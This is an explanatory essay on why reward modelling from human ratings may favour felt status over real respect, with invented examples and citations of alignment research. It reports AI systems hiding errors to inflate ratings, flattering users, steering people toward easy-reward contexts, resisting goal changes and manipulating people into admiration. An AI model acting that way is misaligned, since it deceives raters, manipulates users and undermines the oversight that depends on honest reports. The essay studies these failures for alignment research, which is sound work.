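Reward modelling uses ratings instead of everyday behaviour. People compare pairs of outputs from an AI system, and developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate any output. They then train the system to produce outputs that score well. Companies have used this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The same equation links the ratings to the raters' values.

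Comparisons reveal differences in value but not absolute levels. If someone chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 88 per cent of the time, then with a β of 1, A is one point better than B and B is two points better than C. The values could be 3, 2 and 0, or 103, 102 and 100. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that even unlimited comparisons can't determine a constant added to every value. This is usually harmless, because adding 100 to every value doesn't change which option is best.

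### Three models that predict the same choices

Let R be the regard a person actually receives from their group, and F the regard they feel they receive, on the same scale. The three models below of what the person wants, and the numbers in the examples, are invented for illustration.

- Respect model: value = R
- Feeling model: value = F
- Comparison model: value = R − the average regard that the others in the group receive

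Suppose the manager of the building-supplies office always overestimates his standing by 3 points, so that F = R + 3. If thanking a clerk in public would raise R from 2 to 3, it would raise F from 5 to 6. He gains one point under either model, because the extra 3 cancels out when he compares his options. The respect and feeling models therefore predict the same probability for every choice he makes, so a system couldn't learn which model is right from his choices, however many it observed.

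The models can make the same predictions even if his feelings respond only weakly to his standing. If F = 0.5R + 3, each choice makes half as much difference to F as to R, so a man who wants F and has a β of 2 behaves exactly like a man who wants R and has a β of 1. A system that has to estimate β from the same choices cannot tell the two men apart. The comparison model also makes the same predictions, as long as his choices don't affect how much regard the others receive.

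*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that several reward functions typically fit the data, no matter how much data there is, but that this often doesn't matter because they all lead to the same outcome. It wouldn't matter here if F always rose and fell with R, but an AI system can change one without the other. A chatbot that praises the manager all day raises F without changing R, so a system that had learned the wrong model from his past behaviour would now treat him differently from one that had learned the right model.

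When a person's felt status differs from her actual rank but she doesn't know it, her choices are weak evidence of which one she wants. Suppose a historian's colleagues praise her to her face and mock her in private, and she keeps having lunch with them. A system that knew about the mockery, and assumed that she did too, would conclude that she wanted only to feel respected. But she would also go to lunch if she wanted real respect, since she thinks she is getting it. To interpret her choices, a system needs to represent what she believes as well as what she wants.

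It is hard to infer beliefs and wants together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simple explanations cannot rule out absurd ones, such as people consistently choosing what they want least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort, and giving more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. On that assumption, the historian's belief is an understandable mistake, because years of friendly lunches are decent evidence of respect.

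### Flattery or criticism

Suppose a trainee architect shows an AI assistant a draft of a talk for her colleagues. If the assistant flatters her, her felt status (F) rises by 2 and her actual rank (R) stays the same. If it criticizes the draft honestly, F falls by 1 now, but she improves the talk and R rises by 1 later.

| Model | Value of flattery | Value of criticism | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
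| Respect | 0 | +1 | Criticism |
| Feeling, counting only today | +2 | −1 | Flattery |
| Comparison, if only she gets help | 0 | +1 | Criticism |
| Comparison, if all her colleagues get equally good help | 0 | 0 | Neither |

The feeling model can also favour criticism if it counts future days. Suppose the effect of flattery wears off overnight, whereas after the talk she notices her colleagues' greater respect and F is one point higher for several days. Criticism then beats flattery if the improvement lasts more than three days, or more than six if she gives future days half as much weight as today. A trainee who asks for criticism may therefore want real respect, or she may be willing to wait to feel respected. But if the assistant can flatter her every day without the effect weakening, the feeling model favours flattery however many future days it counts.

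Many people also weigh the future inconsistently. The trainee might decide on Monday to ask for criticism on Friday, then ask for praise when Friday comes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) analyses which reward functions a system cannot tell apart when people discount the future in such ways. A system watching the trainee would have to determine whether she wants something different on Friday or is only less patient.

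An unpleasant implication of the comparison model is that the assistant could raise the trainee's relative standing one point by lowering all her colleagues' standing one point. It could also flatter her colleagues when they asked for help, so that their talks stayed bad.

### Observations that would separate the models

The clearest test is a choice that someone makes knowing the praise is false. If the trainee knows that the assistant praises every draft and still prefers its praise to criticism, the respect model can't easily explain her choice. She might have another reason, though, such as needing to calm down before going on stage. Users' choice of flattering chatbots is weaker evidence, because many users seem to believe the flattery.

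Another test is whether she wants to know if her colleagues secretly despise her work. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that they do, and that she could win back 2 points of regard if she knew. Under the respect model, finding out would gain her an expected 0.6 points (0.3 × 2), so she should ask a frank colleague. Under the feeling model, she might do better to ask a kind one who will reassure her, provided she can believe the answer. Here too she could have other motives, such as fear of losing her job.

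Regret can also help distinguish the models. Like the deceived historian, a trainee who wanted real respect would see the years before she learned the truth as a failure, while one who wanted only to feel respected would not. But people may also express regret because it sounds better than admitting they were content with an illusion.

Ordinary records of behaviour will contain few such cases, since people who have misjudged their standing usually don't know it. The uncertainty that Russell recommends is therefore useful in practice, because an assistant that is unsure whether the trainee wants R or F has a reason to ask, before it replies, whether she would like encouragement or a frank opinion. Her answer would be useful but not conclusive, because she may ask for frankness to seem able to take it.

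### Why ratings favour the feeling

Raters can report only what they perceive. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. If an installation fails and the assistant hides the error, the user may assume that it worked and rate that attempt above one where the error was visible. Training on these ratings then teaches the assistant to hide errors.

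Lang and colleagues distinguish how good an outcome is from how good it looks to the rater, and show that standard training maximises how good it looks. They define two ways this can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the AI makes its results look better than they are. In overjustification, it gives up some actual performance to make a good impression, for example by filling a log with needless detail. They prove that when what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, if training on her ratings produces worse behaviour than the best possible, that behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

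R and F fit the pattern in their paper, although the paper is not about status. Suppose the trainee compares the flattering reply with the critical one as soon as she has read them. F is 3 points higher after the flattery, so with a β of 1 she will prefer it 95 per cent of the time. She would do this even if she wanted only real respect, because F is her best estimate of R. The feeling model can therefore fit immediate ratings even if it is wrong.

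Developers could ask her again after the talk, when she has seen how her colleagues reacted. That would help if she can read their reactions, but polite applause might mislead her. Developers could also change the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that companies usually ask raters whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it. Asking about these qualities should reduce the appeal of flattery, but a rater still has to judge whether the reply seems truthful.

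As a correction, Lang and Forré (2025) suggest in a later paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, that a system should treat a rating as a judgment of what the rater believes happened. In their example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes only hovered in front of it. From the camera's angle it seemed to be holding the ball, so people rated it highly. A system that represented what they believed could learn that people like grasping, not hovering.

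Lang and Forré describe an outcome by its features. Each feature has a weight, which is how much the rater cares about it. The rating is the sum of each feature's weight times the strength the rater believes it has. The true value is the same sum calculated with the features' actual strengths. The table applies this to three invented ratings by the trainee.

| What the assistant said | Gain in regard she believes in | Gain in feeling respected | Her rating |
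|---|---|---|---|
| Mild praise that she believes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Strong praise that she believes | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Praise that she knows is empty | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Her ratings of the two kinds of praise she believes show only that the weights of feeling and regard add up to 2. Her rating of the empty praise shows that feeling has a weight of 0.4, so regard must have a weight of 1.6. The system can now correct her ratings. She gives believable flattery a 4, but it adds 2 points of feeling and no regard, so it is worth 0.8. She rates criticism at −2 when she first reads it, because she feels less respected and thinks she is. But it raises regard by one point and lowers feeling by one point, so it is worth 1.2. Criticism is therefore better for her, although she rated flattery 6 points higher.

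Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs, in combination, cover every mix of features that can occur. In the example, this depends entirely on the praise she knows is empty. The system also has to represent that she saw through the praise on that occasion and not on the others. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to approximate raters' beliefs, but their work is theoretical and they don't test this.

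### Fear, respect and different audiences

A system that learned a single quantity called status would treat fear and respect as interchangeable. Suppose a manager asks an AI how to get his staff to accept a new rota. If he threatens to cut their overtime, his dominance rises by 2 points and his prestige falls by 1. If he consults them, his prestige rises by 1 point and his dominance stays the same. A system that added dominance and prestige together would score both plans equally, even though consulting the staff is the better plan if he wants to be admired.

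Consider a man who has shouted at people for years because he believes it earns him their admiration. A system that learned his values only from his behaviour could wrongly infer that he wants people to fear him. It would therefore need to represent dominance (being feared) separately from prestige (being admired), along with how he thinks each of his actions affects the two.

It would also need to know whose regard he wants. Suppose he gains one point of regard from an evening at his choir and three from an evening on an online forum. A system that added up the regard he gets from each group would have a reason to steer him towards the forum, even if he cares much more about the choir. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a general version of this problem, in which an AI rewarded in many contexts has an incentive to keep people in those where rewards come easily.

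They suggest designing systems that rank outcomes within a context but have no preference between contexts. Such an assistant would help the manager sing better at choir practice and write better posts on the forum, but let him decide how to divide his evenings. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build this at scale.

### When everyone wants to come first

Serving several people at once raises a further problem, because they cannot all outrank each other. One common proposal is for the AI to maximise a weighted sum of how well each person's wants are satisfied. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that this follows from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, if everyone's preferences meet certain rationality conditions and the AI always prefers any option that everybody prefers.

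Suppose five colleagues receive regard of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and each wants what the comparison model describes, which is more regard than the others receive on average. Their differences from the average of the others are +2.5, +1.25, 0, −1.25 and −2.5, which add up to 0. The total would be 0 whatever regard each person received, so a system that weighted the five equally would rate an office where everyone respects each other the same as one where everyone despises each other.

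A system that maximised how people feel they compare with others could do so in a bad way, by telling each of the five in private that they were the most respected. If each then felt two points above the rest, the total would be 10, although nobody's standing had changed.

The problem is less severe if people also care about how highly others regard them in absolute terms. The comparisons still cancel out in the group's total, but the absolute levels do not, so a system working for the whole group would try to raise the regard each person receives. Five assistants that each worked for one colleague might instead try to lower the other colleagues' standing.

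Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have many AI systems, each following norms agreed on by the people affected, than one system that maximises everyone's combined preferences. Such a norm could forbid an assistant from belittling its user's colleagues. They also argue that some people should be able to veto what a majority wants. Their example is copyright holders, who might veto a chatbot that copies their stories even if most users would enjoy it. By the same reasoning, if the rest of an office would enjoy looking down on one person, that person could have a veto too.

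### Wanting not to care

People sometimes want status and wish they didn't. Suppose a man keeps buying expensive watches to impress his old schoolmates, although he thinks it is foolish to care about their opinion. An AI that learned only from his purchases would help him find another watch.

One remedy is to give people what they would want if they knew more or thought harder. This works if the desire depends on a mistake, as when the man would stop buying watches if he learned that nobody had noticed them, but not if he knows all the facts and still wants them. *Position* (2026) argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, and acknowledges that its approach would rule out a vast range of preferences people have. The man might be grateful, but someone else would have to decide which of his desires counted as flaws.

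Byrnes proposes that the brain has a reward for other people's good opinion, which he calls Approval Reward. He thinks people's aspirations about what to desire come mostly from this reward, because they endorse the desires that would impress their friends and idols. If he is right, the man may disown his interest in his schoolmates' opinion because his new friends find vanity embarrassing. He would then be seeking his new friends' approval instead of his schoolmates'. He may still be better off, but an AI system couldn't assume that the desires he endorses are free of the wish for approval.

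An AI can also change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we judge AI systems only by whether they satisfy people's expressed preferences, we cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes their wants. If an assistant gradually led the man to care more about its praise than his schoolmates', he would be much easier to satisfy.

### Whether preferences are the right target

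Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI researchers rely too heavily on preferences. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. The trainee may prefer praise because it feels good, because it calms her nerves or because she thinks it is true, and each reason would lead her to choose differently in new situations. They propose that systems should model people as judging options by several values, such as honesty and kindness, and weighing those values against each other where they can before deciding. Sometimes people cannot weigh the values against each other, and neither option is better.

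They also object that AI methods often treat preferences as "asocial", meaning independent of what other people want and of society's norms. The desire for respect shows why this is a problem, because how far it is satisfied depends on what other people think and feel.

They would align an AI with the standards that suit its role rather than with preferences. A good editor tells a writer what is wrong with a draft, so an AI editor should do the same whatever mixture of R and F the writer wants. This avoids much of the identification problem. But they also say that a good assistant understands the values of the person it serves, and that systems would still have to learn each user's preferences. For example, a thoughtful editor is gentler with someone who goes on stage in ten minutes. The standards for an AI companion are less clear, since people disagree about how honest a comforting friend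 should be.

Several later works take a similar view. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods treat preferences as if they never changed and were the same for everyone. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick models of value" as an alternative. A 2026 research brief from the IEAI at the Technical University of Munich notes that most widely used AI systems are still built on the assumption that following people's preferences means following their values, although some kinds of preference reflect what people need better than others.

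A defender of preferences could reply that people can have preferences about facts as well as feelings. If the trainee prefers real respect, an assistant that satisfied her preference would criticise the draft. On this view, the mistake in the example was to infer her preference from her immediate ratings. That seems right but incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade comfort against time. But satisfying a preference for respect is harder, because the system has to know what respect is and who feels it.

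### Approval as a motive for AI

Byrnes argues that Approval Reward also shapes what people expect of AI. Most of us find it natural that someone trying to help will stop if we dislike the help, that people's goals change over the years, and that most people follow rules when nobody is watching. He attributes these intuitions largely to Approval Reward. An AI that wanted only to bring about some result would have no such reason to stop, and would resist changes to its goal because they would make that result less likely.

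Byrnes thinks much of the disagreement about how hard it will be to align AI with human goals comes from different assumptions about Approval Reward. Optimists assume that advanced AI will have something like it, while pessimists assume that it won't. Language models behave to some extent as if they had it, because they learn from what humans write. Byrnes takes no side on whether this will last, but he expects systems that get their abilities mainly from reinforcement learning to lack it unless programmers build it in. His explanation is plausible, but it rests on a theory that is hard to test.

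If programmers did build it in, a difference like the one between R and F would arise, because an AI can seek either people's informed approval or the appearance of it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues that "coming across as honest" is easier for an AI to learn than honesty, because people's immediate reactions depend on how it comes across. He also worries that a very powerful AI that wanted admiration would brainwash people into admiring it.

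Byrnes sees some hope in the kind of pride that doesn't depend on anyone's actual reaction. For example, people can try to act as a fictional hero would want, and they cannot manipulate the hero into approving. He tentatively suggests building an AI that dislikes being confused and comes to take pride in understanding things and explaining them honestly, much as someone who loves wine may become proud of knowing about it. He has not worked out how to do this, and he admits the plan sounds convoluted.
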